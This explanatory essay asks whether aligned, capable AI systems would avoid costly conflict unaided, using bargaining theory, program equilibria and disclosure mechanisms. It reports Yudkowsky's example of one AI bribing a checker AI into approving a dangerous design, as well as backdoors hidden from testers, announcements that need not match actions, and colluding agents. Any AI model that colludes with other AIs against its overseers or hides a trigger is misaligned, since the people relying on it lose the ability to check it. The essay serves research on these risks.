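# Would aligned and capable AI systems avoid costly conflict by default?

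## What would costly conflict among AI systems be, and why is it puzzling?

Costly conflict is an outcome that leaves every party to a dispute worse off than some other outcome they could have reached. War is the usual example, because both sides lose people and equipment that a settlement would have spared. Many lawsuits and trade wars also qualify. AI systems could come into costly conflict because people, companies and states with different interests have begun to let AI systems act for them. Whoever an AI system acts for is its principal. An AI that buys for one firm may have to haggle with an AI that sells for another, and AI systems may come to bargain, threaten and fight for rival governments.

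Researchers disagree about how much separate attention costly conflict among AI systems deserves. Some think that AI systems able to wage a destructive war will also be able to find a deal that both sides prefer. The researcher Allan Dafoe has named the strongest form of this idea the super-cooperative AGI hypothesis. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) On this view, general progress in making AI capable and faithful to those it acts for would also prevent such conflict. Others think that some causes of war have little to do with stupidity or malice and could still lead very capable agents to fight. Both camps use concepts from game theory and the study of war between states.

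### Two states that delegate a crisis

Suppose two states, A and B, both claim a strait and its shipping revenue. Each government has authorised an AI system to make offers, issue threats and move forces, because it fears that human staff would react too slowly. The crisis ends if the two AIs agree on how to divide the revenue, but if they don't, one of them may attack.

Governments say they do not want delegation to go this far. Lawder and Chiacu (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, reported the US Treasury Secretary's account of an agreement between the American and Chinese presidents that humans should always have a part in military decisions that use AI. But smaller steps are under way. Tucker (June 2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, described software agents meant to help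 commanders choose what to strike more quickly. Competition could also push delegation further. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect systems that act on their own to have an advantage over systems that wait for a human, which gives each rival a motive to remove the human before the others do.

Payne (2026) simulated something close to the full case in *AI Arms and Influence*, with three language models playing the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games. On every turn, each model announced an intention and then chose an action, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear attack. The action did not have to match the announcement. Neither side saw the other's choice before making its own, so both could escalate, each expecting the other to back down. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only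 the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

### Faithful to whom?

Whether a war between the two AIs would show that somebody had built them badly depends on what building them well means. Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, gave a widely used definition of intent alignment on the podcast AXRP (2021): an AI is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its principal wants it to do. This definition covers an AI's motives but not its ability, so an intent-aligned AI can still misread an instruction or botch a negotiation, just as a devoted human assistant can.

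Intent alignment also ties an AI to one principal. If A's system is aligned with A and B's system is aligned with B, each tries to get the strait's revenue for its own side, and neither has any obligation to the other. Hammond and colleagues conclude that aligning AI agents with different actors cannot be enough to prevent conflict when those actors' interests diverge. The same problem arises in commerce. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents that deal with one another across company boundaries, describes agents that each rationally pursue their own goals but together cause harm, as when users of a shared resource exhaust it. Human markets have long had such failures, but with AI agents the harmful behaviour can arise while the agent is running, without its principal having asked for it or knowing about it.

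Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, concentrate on unendorsed conflict, which arises from decisions that none of the AIs' principals would approve on reflection. If A's government orders its AI to seize the strait whatever the losses, and would stand by that order on reflection, the resulting war is not unendorsed, however terrible it is. Better engineering of the AI will not remove the government's wish for war. But if the two AIs trade ultimatums for ten minutes and start a war that would appal both governments, the war is unendorsed, and a different design might have prevented it.

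The relevant judgement is the one the principal would have reached, on proper reflection, when it put the AI to work. The timing matters because an AI could gradually talk its principal into a war, and the principal's approval by then would prove little. This standard is vague because nobody has a precise account of what counts as proper reflection. It works best for wars so plainly senseless that they would be judged the same way under any account.

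### Efficiency, equilibrium and two small games

An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no alternative would make one party better off without making another worse off. An efficient outcome can still be unfair. If A takes the whole strait without fighting and B gets nothing, the outcome is efficient, because any gain for B would have to come from A. Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome that falls short of Pareto efficiency when the parties' interests partly overlap and partly clash. This includes war, overfishing and regulatory races to the bottom. Their definition is slightly broader than one that requires an alternative better for every party, but the two are equivalent whenever the parties can divide a gain between them.

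Game theorists study whether parties will reach an efficient outcome using the idea of a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only its own. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example of a game whose equilibrium is bad for everyone. In the version below, each state decides whether to arm around the strait or hold back. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

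| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A arms** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by arming and 3 by holding back. If B arms, A gets 1 by arming and 0 by holding back. A therefore arms regardless of what it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. Each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. More intelligence does not help, since both have reasoned correctly. Clifton observes in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, the second part of the 2022 series, that a binding contract would help. Without one, the rational choice is to arm.

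Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Here each state either yields or stands firm.

| | B yields | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **A stands firm** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

The worst outcome, in which both stand firm, is not an equilibrium, because either side would gain by yielding. In two equilibria, one side stands firm while the other yields. Both are efficient, but each side prefers a different one. Let q be the probability that A assigns to B's yielding. A's expected payoff is 4q from standing firm and 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q, from yielding, so standing firm has the higher expected payoff whenever q is above two thirds. If each side puts the other's chance of yielding at 80 per cent, both stand firm and get nothing, even though each made the best choice given its beliefs. Players can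 be rational, in the sense of maximising expected payoff, and still have wrong beliefs about each other, so, as Clifton stresses, rational players need not be in equilibrium.

### A prize worth 100

In the case of the strait, suppose the prize is worth 100 in total. If the states fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and the war reduces each side's payoff by 10 whoever wins. On average, war is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B.

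| Outcome | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War, on average | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| War that A wins | 90 | −10 | 80 |
| War that B wins | −10 | 90 | 80 |
| Peaceful split, 60 to A and 40 to B | 60 | 40 | 100 |

A prefers a peaceful split to war if it receives more than 50. B prefers one if it receives more than 30, which leaves less than 70 for A. Both sides therefore do better than they would in war under any split that gives A between 50 and 70. This range of splits is the bargaining range, and its width of 20 equals the amount that fighting would destroy.

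The political scientist James Fearon showed how general this is in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He scales the prize to 1 and writes p for A's chance of winning and c_A and c_B for each side's cost of war. Both sides then prefer peace whenever A's share lies between p − c_A and p + c_B. The upper limit is above the lower one as long as fighting costs anything. A change in military strength moves the range without closing it. If A's chance of victory rises to 0.9, the range runs from 80 to 100, and B should concede most of the strait. Lower costs of war narrow the range. If fighting cost each side only 1, the range would run from 59 to 61, so a deal would still exist, but the talks would have little room for error.

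Three assumptions support the result: the parties know that there is some true probability of victory, even if they are unsure what it is; they can divide the prize as finely as they like; and they do not enjoy gambling for its own sake. Fearon thinks none of these is especially demanding. He compares a leader who violates the third to a compulsive gambler, and gives Hitler as a possible example.

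Risk aversion makes peace easier. Suppose the value of a share rises with its square root, so that a quarter of the prize is worth half as much to its owner as the whole. On a scale where the whole prize is worth 1 and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, war is worth 0.5 to A, as much as getting 25 units of the prize for certain. It is worth 0.3 to B, as much as getting 9 units for certain. Both sides therefore prefer any split that gives A between 25 and 91 units to war. Even if neither side lost anything by fighting, the range would run from 36 to 84, because each side would accept less than its expected share to avoid the gamble.

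### Why fight at all?

This raises the question Fearon put at the centre of the study of war: why would rational parties ever fight when both know beforehand that fighting will destroy resources? Whichever side wins, both would have been better off agreeing to that result without fighting. Suppose A would win a war over the strait and end up with 90, while B ended up with −10. If B handed over the strait at the start, A would have 100 and B would have 0.

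Several familiar explanations of war do not explain why the two sides fight instead of making a deal. One is that states go to war when they expect to gain. In the example both sides expect to gain, by 50 and 30, but both would do better with a 60–40 split. Another is that no world government exists to stop an aggressor. This explains why A is free to attack, but not why A would give up 10 for something it could get by negotiating. A third is that a declining state must strike a rising one before it is too late, but the rising state has a strong reason to offer concessions that would make the attack not worthwhile.

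Fearon set aside two other explanations for war: that leaders are irrational, and that its harms fall on soldiers and citizens rather than on the leaders who start it. Both may matter a good deal in human history, but his narrower question suits AI systems because one hope for them is that they will judge better than people do. Hammond and colleagues allow that robust AI systems might avoid some of the errors that escalate human crises, by taking in more information and estimating their own uncertainty more accurately. If error were the only cause of war, capable AIs would probably avoid it, so the worry is about causes that would remain even without error.

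Fearon found three answers that survive scrutiny:

- **Private information.** One side may know something about its strength or its willingness to fight that the other does not, and may have reason to bluff about it.
- **Commitment problems.** A deal may be better than war for both sides, and yet at least one of them would later gain by breaking it, with nobody to hold it to its word.
- **Indivisible prizes.** Some things, such as a throne, may not come in shares, so that no available settlement falls inside the bargaining range.

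He thought the last of these the weakest, because parties can usually pay each other, trade one issue against another or take turns. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, went further and argued that it is not a separate answer. Clifton illustrates this with two countries that both want a holy site. They could avoid a war by drawing lots for the site, with odds that match their chances of winning the war. But the loser would have no reason to accept the result unless something bound it to do so, so the obstacle is the countries' inability to commit to the result rather than the indivisibility of the site.

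Writers on AI have adopted this account with few changes. AI Safety Book's *Conflict*, a textbook chapter, lists shifts in power, information problems and indivisible prizes among the factors that might lead AI agents to fight instead of negotiating. Clifton adds coordination failures like those in the game of Chicken, arguing that two rational agents can fail to reach a good settlement even when they have full information and all their promises are binding.

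### What each side has to defend

Clifton and colleagues then ask when technical work aimed specifically at conflict among AGIs would make a difference beyond general work on alignment and capability. They name two conditions, both of which must hold.

The first condition is that AGIs will not always avoid conflict by themselves. This could be true because conflict is not costly to them, for instance if one of them values the other's losses enough to prefer war to any deal. Or conflict might be costly to them, but they might still be unable to avoid it if they become able to start a war before they can make trustworthy agreements.

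The second condition is that intent alignment does not make the extra work redundant, which could also hold in two ways. Intent alignment might not be enough to prevent conflict, since AIs faithful to their principals might still blunder into wars that no principal would endorse. Or it might not be necessary, because developers could make an AI less prone to fight even if they failed to align it, for example by not training it in contests that reward it for harming its rivals.

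| Question | Answer that favours leaving conflict to general progress | Answer that favours separate work |
|---|---|---|
| Is conflict always costly to the AIs themselves? | Yes | No |
| Are AIs capable of costly conflict also capable of avoiding it? | Yes | No |
| Is intent alignment sufficient to prevent unendorsed conflict? | Yes | No |
| Is intent alignment necessary for reducing conflict? | Yes | No |

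The two sides' burdens of proof are less equal than they look in the table. People who would leave conflict to general progress need a yes to both of the first two questions or to both of the last two. Their opponents need at least one no in each pair. Even if everyone agreed that intent alignment would prevent every unendorsed war, separate work on conflict could still be worthwhile, because alignment might fail. That would depend on whether anyone could do something about the conflicts of misaligned AIs, which is the question in the last row. For AI systems that are already both aligned and capable, only the first three rows matter.

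Answering no in each pair would not complete the argument for separate work either, because the two conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Work on conflict might meet both and still be too difficult, or have too little effect, to be worth the effort. Nor is it enough to show that a war between capable AIs is logically possible, which few people deny. Clifton and colleagues expect the real disagreements to be about how likely such wars are, how much they would destroy, and how far a given piece of research would lower the odds. In the dispute over the strait, war wastes 20 out of 100. A 5 per cent chance of war therefore means that the two states together lose 1 on average, while a one-in-a-million chance means they lose almost nothing on average.

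## Why might capable AIs be expected to find efficient deals unaided?

General progress in AI might be enough to prevent costly conflict, because fighting destroys value that a deal could preserve. War over the strait destroys 20 of the 100 at stake. An AI that secured even a small part of that 20 for its principal through a deal would do better than one that fought, and more capable AIs should miss fewer of these gains.

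### Coase and the cost of making a deal

The economist Ronald Coase made this argument about polluters and their neighbours. Suppose a factory earns 50 by releasing smoke that costs its neighbour 80. If the law lets the factory pollute, the neighbour can pay it 65 to stop, and each comes out 15 ahead. Now suppose the smoke is worth 100 to the factory and the law protects the neighbour. The factory can buy permission for 90, and each gains 10. In both cases the smoke continues only if it is worth more than the harm it does, and the law determines who pays whom.

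This works only if transaction costs are low. These are the costs of finding each other, agreeing on terms and making sure that both parties keep to them. If negotiating and policing a division of the strait cost the two states 25, they would lose more by settling than the 20 they lose by fighting. If AI systems could do the same work for 2, settling would leave the states 18 better off than fighting.

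Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues write in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents could learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low cost. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, writes that AI is already "collapsing" such costs. Krier, who heads a policy team at Google DeepMind, presents the boldest version of the idea in the essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. In one example, a delivery truck's agent learns that there is a price for entering a street where a child has asthma, and either pays the residents or takes another route. In another, the agents of 10,000 residents form a coalition almost instantly and name a single price for accepting a factory's emissions. Krier hopes such bargaining might one day help with disputes between states.

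States are the hardest case for this argument. If the trucking company refuses to pay, Krier wants a court to make it pay, but two rival governments have no such court above them. Krier also acknowledges a problem that the economist Daron Acemoglu calls the political Coase theorem: whoever holds political power cannot credibly promise not to abuse it later, because nobody can enforce a contract against the sovereign. Krier replies that public, clearly priced deals would make a betrayal more embarrassing, but embarrassment may restrain an elected government more than an army that is about to win.

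Even within markets, easy bargaining may not be enough to produce efficient deals by default. Shahidi and colleagues warn that everyone could have good reason to adopt AI agents and still end up in a poor equilibrium, especially if the agents' dealings affect outsiders, if the agents are imperfectly aligned, or if some parties know things that others do not. Their analysis also excludes superintelligence. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes the outcome as "a design choice" that depends on which mechanisms and institutions people build.

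### A program that cooperates with its copy

Two AIs might keep a deal without a court to enforce it if each could see in advance how the other will act. Game theorists study this with program games, in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other players' programs before acting. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) showed that players who submit such programs can rationally cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma even if they meet only once.

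In the arming game, each state gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both arm. Suppose both states submit the same short program, which holds back if the other program is identical to it and arms otherwise.

- If neither state changes its program, the texts match, both programs hold back, and each state gets 3.
- If A switches to a program that always arms, the texts differ. B's program arms too, and A gets 1.
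- If A switches to a program that always holds back, the texts still differ, B's program arms, and A gets 0.

If A submits any other program, B's program will arm, so A cannot get more than 1 by switching. The same is true for B, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, or a program equilibrium for short. The idea is older than Tennenholtz's paper. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces it to work by McAfee in 1984.

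A promise of the form "I will if you will" can easily become circular. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both advertisements. The copy-checking program avoids this circularity because it responds to the other program's text, which exists before either side acts, rather than to the other side's action.

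Its weakness is that it accepts only an exact copy, so one extra space in B's file would make both sides arm. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call such equilibria "very brittle" and study programs that run the other program to see what it does, so that two programs that behave alike get the same treatment. Without some way to stop, A's program would run B's, which would run A's, and so on for ever. One solution is a program that holds back unconditionally 5 per cent of the time and otherwise runs the other program and copies its choice. When two of these meet, the chain eventually reaches a run that holds back, and every earlier run copies it. If B instead submits a program that always arms, A's program arms 95 per cent of the time. B then gets 5 when it arms alone and 1 when both arm, an average of 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2, compared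 with 3 from cooperation.

Language models can already read simple strategies written as code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88 per cent of the time, and still scored 84 per cent after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. But those strategies were written in an ordinary programming language, while a modern AI system makes its decisions with billions of numerical weights, which are far harder to interpret. A rival may also be unwilling to show its weights.

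### The commitment folk theorem

A "folk theorem" in game theory is a result showing that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. The best-known ones concern repeated games, in which players can punish a cheat in later rounds. Kalai and colleagues proved one for games played only once. It uses commitment devices, meaning anything that fixes a player's move based on the device the other player has chosen. Such a device can be a program, a contract or a lawyer with a known style.

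Their theorem says that for any game with two players and finitely many moves, there is a set of devices that makes every feasible, individually rational pair of payoffs an equilibrium. A pair is individually rational if each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the other tried to minimize its payoff. In the arming game that minimum is 1, so the efficient result of 3 each qualifies. The players must have complete information about the game, and their devices must be binding and able to respond to one another. Using the devices must also be voluntary, so either player can play the original game without committing.

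The theorem covers even cases where no fixed pair of moves would satisfy both sides. Kalai and colleagues give an example in which each side can fight for a prize or relinquish it:

| | B fights | B relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **A fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **A relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Each side does better by fighting whatever the other does, so without commitments both fight and get 2. They would do better to toss a coin for the prize, which is worth 5 to each on average, but the loser would then want to fight. Commitment devices can bind both sides to the result. Each side submits a number between 0 and 1, and the devices add the two numbers and drop any whole part of the sum. If the remainder is below one half, A gets the prize, and otherwise B does. As long as one side picks its number at random, the other cannot change the odds. If the two sides' devices specify different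 lotteries, both sides fight, so a side that tries to change the terms can expect no more than 2. Clifton's two countries lacked an enforceable draw like this when they both wanted the holy site.

This result strongly supports the optimist's case, because wherever the conditions hold, the structure of the game does not force the players into waste. But the theorem shows only that efficient equilibria exist, not that players will choose one, or that they will choose the same one. Mutual arming is also a program equilibrium, because if B's program always arms, A can do no better than to arm as well. The two states could also write programs to enforce any split of the strait that gives A between 50 and 70, but A would prefer to get 70 and B would prefer that A get 50.

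Kalai and colleagues accept that their equilibria need "a high degree of coordination". They give the example of a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office with a huge stack of contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. The two would almost certainly fail without talking, but Kalai and colleagues think ordinary conversation would usually solve the problem. That seems reasonable when both people mainly want a sale. It is less reassuring when each strongly prefers a different contract, because capable agents could still fail to agree on one.

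A short menu of options can remove the difficulty. In another of their examples, a divorcing couple faces a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each spouse may hire one of two kinds of lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. Hiring the flexible lawyer never leaves a spouse worse off than hiring the tough one and sometimes leaves them better off, so self-interest leads both towards the efficient result. But somebody has to set up that menu and make each lawyer's type visible.

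### Do poor bargainers lose out?

Optimists can also argue that agents will become good at bargaining whatever their goals. In an 80,000 Hours interview with Allan Dafoe, Rob Wiblin suggested that an agent that cannot cooperate is bad at almost any job, so companies will have commercial reasons to fix the problem. He also suggested that a generally intelligent system should be able to work out how to avoid pointless fights, as thoughtful people do. Dafoe largely agreed that cooperative skill would come partly as a by-product of other progress, but he wanted research to develop it before AI systems become powerful.

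Dafoe uses "cooperative skill" to mean the ability to reach mutually beneficial outcomes, which is different from being kind or generous. The friendliness of today's chatbots is therefore weak evidence for the optimistic view. A company that sends an AI to negotiate will want it to represent the company's interests faithfully, and a generous AI could cost the company money.

Competition should favour AIs that find efficient deals. A 60–40 split of the strait is worth 10 more to A than a war, so over ten such disputes the difference comes to 100, as much as the whole strait is worth. Principals whose AIs fight would replace them or lose ground to rivals with better AIs.

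But competition rewards agents for what they get for their own side, which can differ from what is good for both sides together. In the game of Chicken, for example, two players who both stand firm get nothing. Suppose AIs from a large population meet at random to play this game. Some always yield, the rest always stand firm, and the more successful type grows in number. If nearly all of them yield, standing firm earns a payoff of about 4 and yielding only about 3, so the firm type spreads. It stops spreading when two thirds of the population yield, because both types then average about 2.67. One meeting in nine is then between two firm AIs, and both get nothing. Everyone would average 3 if all of them yielded, but selection does not produce that outcome. Cleverer agents could do better by agreeing on a signal for who should yield, if they all accepted the same signal.

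Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran a contest of this sort with language models that wrote programs to play for them. They told some agents to maximise their score without deceiving anyone, others to deceive where it helped, and a third group only to maximise their score. They then calculated how the share of each type would change if the more successful types multiplied. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, both honest and deceptive populations could be stable, and the outcome depended on the starting mix. In a more complicated game, in which players move around a grid collecting coins and can take coins that belong to the other player, the plain score-maximisers drove out both other types.

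Selection also needs many trials. An AI that haggles over prices thousands of times a day will soon reveal its mistakes. Nuclear crises are rare, and a state that loses badly in one may not get the chance to replace its negotiator.

### Fast talkers and exact copies

AI systems also have some advantages over human diplomats. Wiblin pointed out in the 80,000 Hours interview that two AIs could exchange far more words than people would have the patience for. Unlike a human diplomat, an AI negotiator can also be copied, so A's government could give B a copy to test in thousands of imaginary disputes. If the copy kept every bargain of a certain kind, B would have some reason to expect the original to do the same.

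Human negotiators often stall or posture because the other side could exploit whatever they reveal. Dafoe suggested that two AIs could instead negotiate inside a sealed computer that releases only a proposed deal or a notice that they reached none. Each AI could then tell the other the least its side would accept without revealing it to the other government.

Dafoe also gave reasons why AIs might find cooperation harder than people do. People share a biology and much of their culture, and people in democracies can read each other's newspapers. An AI might have goals that no human has, or be willing to risk everything on a coin toss. It might also contain a backdoor, a hidden trigger that reverses its behaviour. B could test its copy for months without setting off the trigger, and might miss it even after inspecting the system's internal workings closely. The value of copying therefore depends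 on how well B can inspect the system and confirm that A is using the same version it gave B.

### The super-cooperative AGI hypothesis

Dafoe's super-cooperative AGI hypothesis is the strongest form of the optimistic case. It holds that as AI develops into AGI, it will become so good at cooperating that AGIs can solve the world's coordination problems among themselves. If so, Dafoe told 80,000 Hours, people need not work on those problems separately. They could concentrate on making AGI safe and aligned, and leave it to AGI to prevent wars and settle trade disputes. Dafoe thinks researchers should work out what the hypothesis requires and how to tell whether AI is on course to fulfil it. The hypothesis might prove only partly right, with AIs cooperating much better than people do but still fighting occasionally, or AIs might turn out to be worse at cooperating than people.

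Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for predicting that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, expects superintelligent AIs to cooperate well with one another. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) imagines humanity alongside 20 superintelligences with different goals. He thinks the natural equilibrium is that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity", because the AIs could coordinate by reasoning about one another's code, much as players in a program game do, while people could not reason about that code reliably enough to join in.

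In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI that secretly wants to fill the universe with staples designs nanotechnology for its human owners. The owners ask a second AI, which secretly wants paperclips, to check the design for danger. The first AI could commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves the design. If the second AI can verify that commitment, it has a strong reason to approve. The two AIs would then avoid a costly conflict with each other, but the humans who relied on one to police the other would lose everything.

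This is possible because an outcome is efficient or wasteful only relative to a particular set of parties. Dafoe makes the same point with criminals and with students who cooperate during a test. In a milder case, *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) found that language-model agents tended to cooperate when they had the opportunity. One of the games was a Cournot game, in which rival firms decide how much to produce. Firms that cooperate in such a market produce less and charge more, so they gain at their customers' expense.

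Yudkowsky's 20 superintelligences have goals of their own. If they instead served human principals faithfully, their deals would take those principals' interests into account, and the people at risk would be those with no AI acting for them. His claim also requires the AIs to predict one another reliably from their code. Nobody can yet do that with a large neural network, and backdoors would make it harder, although human inability is only weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do.

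## Could hidden information still lead capable AIs to fight?

The folk theorem of Kalai and colleagues assumes complete information, meaning each player knows what every outcome is worth to the other. Rivals rarely know this about each other. A's government may be able to count B's ships, but it can't see how heavy a loss B's government would tolerate to keep its share of the strait. This private information can lead to war even if both AIs reason perfectly, because A may do better on average by making a demand that B will sometimes reject.

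### A gamble on B's costs

Suppose war is still worth 50 to A, but A doesn't know whether it would cost B 10 or 30. B would win 40 on average before costs, so war is worth 30 to B if its costs are low and 10 if they are high. A makes one final demand, and B accepts if that would leave B at least as well off as fighting.

| A's demand | If war costs B 10 | If war costs B 30 |
|---|---|---|
| **70** | B accepts, A gets 70 | B accepts, A gets 70 |
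| **90** | B fights, A gets 50 on average | B accepts, A gets 90 |

Let h be the probability that B's costs are high. Demanding 90 gives A an average of 90h + 50(1 − h), or 50 + 40h, which is more than 70 whenever h is above 50 per cent. If h is 75 per cent, the average is 80, so A should demand 90 even though this will lead to war one time in four. A more capable AI might estimate h more accurately, but if h is in fact 75 per cent, the best demand is still 90.

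Fearon showed that this holds under very broad conditions. If A cannot learn B's costs and A's own costs are not too large, A's best demand carries some risk of war. This is true even if the two sides agree on who would win. If they disagree, the bargaining range can vanish. Suppose war costs each side 10, A puts its own chance of victory at 60 per cent, and B puts its own at 70 per cent. A then wants at least 50 and B at least 60, a total of 110, but the whole strait is worth only 100.

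Following the game theorist John Harsanyi, Fearon argues that fully rational agents with the same information should make the same estimate. If two such agents disagree, each must know something the other doesn't. They could pool what they know and find a deal that both prefer to war, so the puzzle is why they don't. For example, he asks why German leaders in 1914 did not simply ask Britain and Russia whether they would fight.

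But A would have no reason to believe the answer. If B convinces A that B's costs are low, B keeps 30 instead of 10, so B will claim low costs whether or not that is true. A state may also want to look weaker than it is. Fearon notes that revealing a military capability can help an opponent counter it, or can spoil the chance of a successful first strike.

### Hidden costs and hidden strength

War in this example depends on A's power to make a final demand. A and both kinds of B would prefer a fixed split of 65 to 35 to war. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, prove that if the two sides are unsure only about each other's costs, some bargaining procedures never end in war. Under all of these procedures, what each side receives does not depend on what it privately knows. AIs could agree to use such a procedure, but A would have to give up a gamble worth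 80 for a settlement worth at most 70.

Hidden strength is a harder problem. Suppose A and B are competing for a prize worth 100, and war would cost each side 10. B is equally likely to be weak, with a 20 per cent chance of winning, or strong, with an 80 per cent chance. A strong B won't accept less than 70. A expects 70 from fighting a weak B and 10 from fighting a strong one, an average of 40. No single split can give B 70 and A 40, because together they exceed 100. A could offer a strong B more than a weak one, but then a weak B will pretend to be strong.

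Fey and Ramsay show that when the costs of war are low, every bargaining procedure that lets either side walk away carries some risk of war. In this example, a single split becomes possible only if war costs each side at least 15. Automated forces could make the problem worse if governments come to see the costs of war as lower because fewer of their own people would die.

### Proof and unraveling

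A won't simply believe what B says about how much it would lose in a war. If B could prove it, A might learn the truth even if B said nothing. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument, known as unraveling, in 1981.

Suppose B's cost could be 10, 20 or 30. When A knows the cost, it offers B 1 more than B would get from war, so that B is sure to accept.

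| War's cost to B | Probability | B's payoff from war | A's demand if it knows the cost | B's payoff from accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 30 | 69 | 31 |
| 20 | 15% | 20 | 79 | 21 |
| 30 | 75% | 10 | 89 | 11 |

If A knows only the probabilities of B's possible costs of fighting, A's best demand is 89, and B fights a quarter of the time. In another version of the example, B can prove its cost if it chooses.

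1. A B with a cost of 10 would get 30 by fighting and 31 by proving its cost, so it proves it.
2. A can now infer that a silent B has a cost of 20 or 30. The higher cost is five times as likely, so A still demands 89 from a silent B. A B with a cost of 20 would get 20 by fighting and 21 by offering proof, so it offers proof too.
3. Only a B with a cost of 30 has reason to stay silent, so its silence gives it away. A demands 89, B accepts, and nobody fights.

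B must be able to prove its cost of fighting, and A must know that it can. Suppose half of the Bs with costs of 10 or 20 cannot prove it. A silent B probably still has a cost of 30, so A demands 89 and war follows one time in eight. Proof must also cost B less than B gains from it. That gain is only 1 here, so B would refuse an inspection that cost it 2. A gains 6.25 on average if B's cost is always revealed, so A could offer to pay for the inspection.

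Being able to prove something can also leave a side worse off than if it had no evidence to show. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) shows that this happens in some equilibria when the side receiving the information would use it to push the other down to the least it would accept, as A does to B. Suppose B's cost is either 10 or 30, with a 40 per cent chance that it is 30. If neither type of B offers proof, A's best demand is 69 and both types keep 31. But if a low-cost B always offers proof, A will demand 89 from a B that offers none, and a high-cost B keeps only 11. Both outcomes are peaceful, but B's government might reasonably prefer an AI that nobody can inspect.

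### When proof exposes a weakness

Inspection can reveal more than the fact in dispute. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a country that could prove its military strength only by admitting inspectors, who would also discover a weak point in its defences. If its rival thinks the country is probably weak, war follows whenever the country is actually strong, even though it could have proved its strength.

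In the dispute over the strait, suppose B's weak point is at one of two sites. If A made a surprise attack on the right site, A would gain 10 and B would lose 25. If it attacked the wrong site, A would lose 15. If A had to guess, it would lose 2.5 on average by attacking, so it wouldn't attack. Once inspectors had found the site, A would attack and B would lose 25. If each side would lose 10 in a war, peace saves only 20 in total, so B would be better off refusing the inspection even if it could keep the whole saving.

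Clifton points out that unraveling would work again if B could prove its strength without revealing the site. That may be hard, especially for an AI, because a rival that reads the AI's code to learn how it will act may also read the secrets stored there.

### Disclosure with conditions attached

Di Giovanni and Clifton's solution is a program that reveals private information only if the other side's program is already bound to use it in an agreed way. They extend the commitment games of Kalai and colleagues to players with private information. Each side submits a device that determines, based on the other side's device, what action to take and whether to disclose its side's private information.

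Suppose A and B submit devices that divide the strait according to each side's true chance of winning. If the devices match, B's device reveals whether B is strong or weak, and both carry out the corresponding split, which gives B 80 if it is strong and 20 if it is weak. If A submits a different device, B's device reveals nothing and B fights.

| | B's payoff from the deal | B's payoff from war | A's payoff from the deal | A's payoff from war |
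|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B is strong** | 80 | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| **B is weak** | 20 | 10 | 80 | 70 |
| **Average for A, which doesn't know which B it faces** | | | 50 | 40 |

Both sides prefer the deal. A weak B cannot pretend to be strong because the device reveals its true strength. A cannot learn B's strength and then demand more because its own device already binds it. Fey and Ramsay found war unavoidable in such cases because their model lets either side walk away at any stage and gives neither a way to prove its strength.

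By the general theorem, devices of this kind can make any feasible set of payoffs an equilibrium if it is "interim individually rational". This means that each player, whatever its private information, expects at least as much as it could get if the others did their best to punish it without revealing their own private information to it. These devices have no equilibrium in which a player expects less than this minimum. The payoffs they can achieve include efficient ones that ordinary bargaining cannot reach.

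The assumptions are strong. Both sides must start out agreeing on how likely each kind of opponent is. They must be able to disclose their information in a form that cannot be faked, read each other's commitment devices, and bind themselves to the result. Binding themselves is a separate problem when power is shifting. They also need a shared source of random numbers, though not a trusted mediator. Di Giovanni and Clifton call the result an idealised standard, which neither human institutions nor AI systems met when they wrote. They warn that AIs built separately may be unable to read each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate. Like the earlier folk theorem, theirs does not determine which of many efficient deals the parties would choose.

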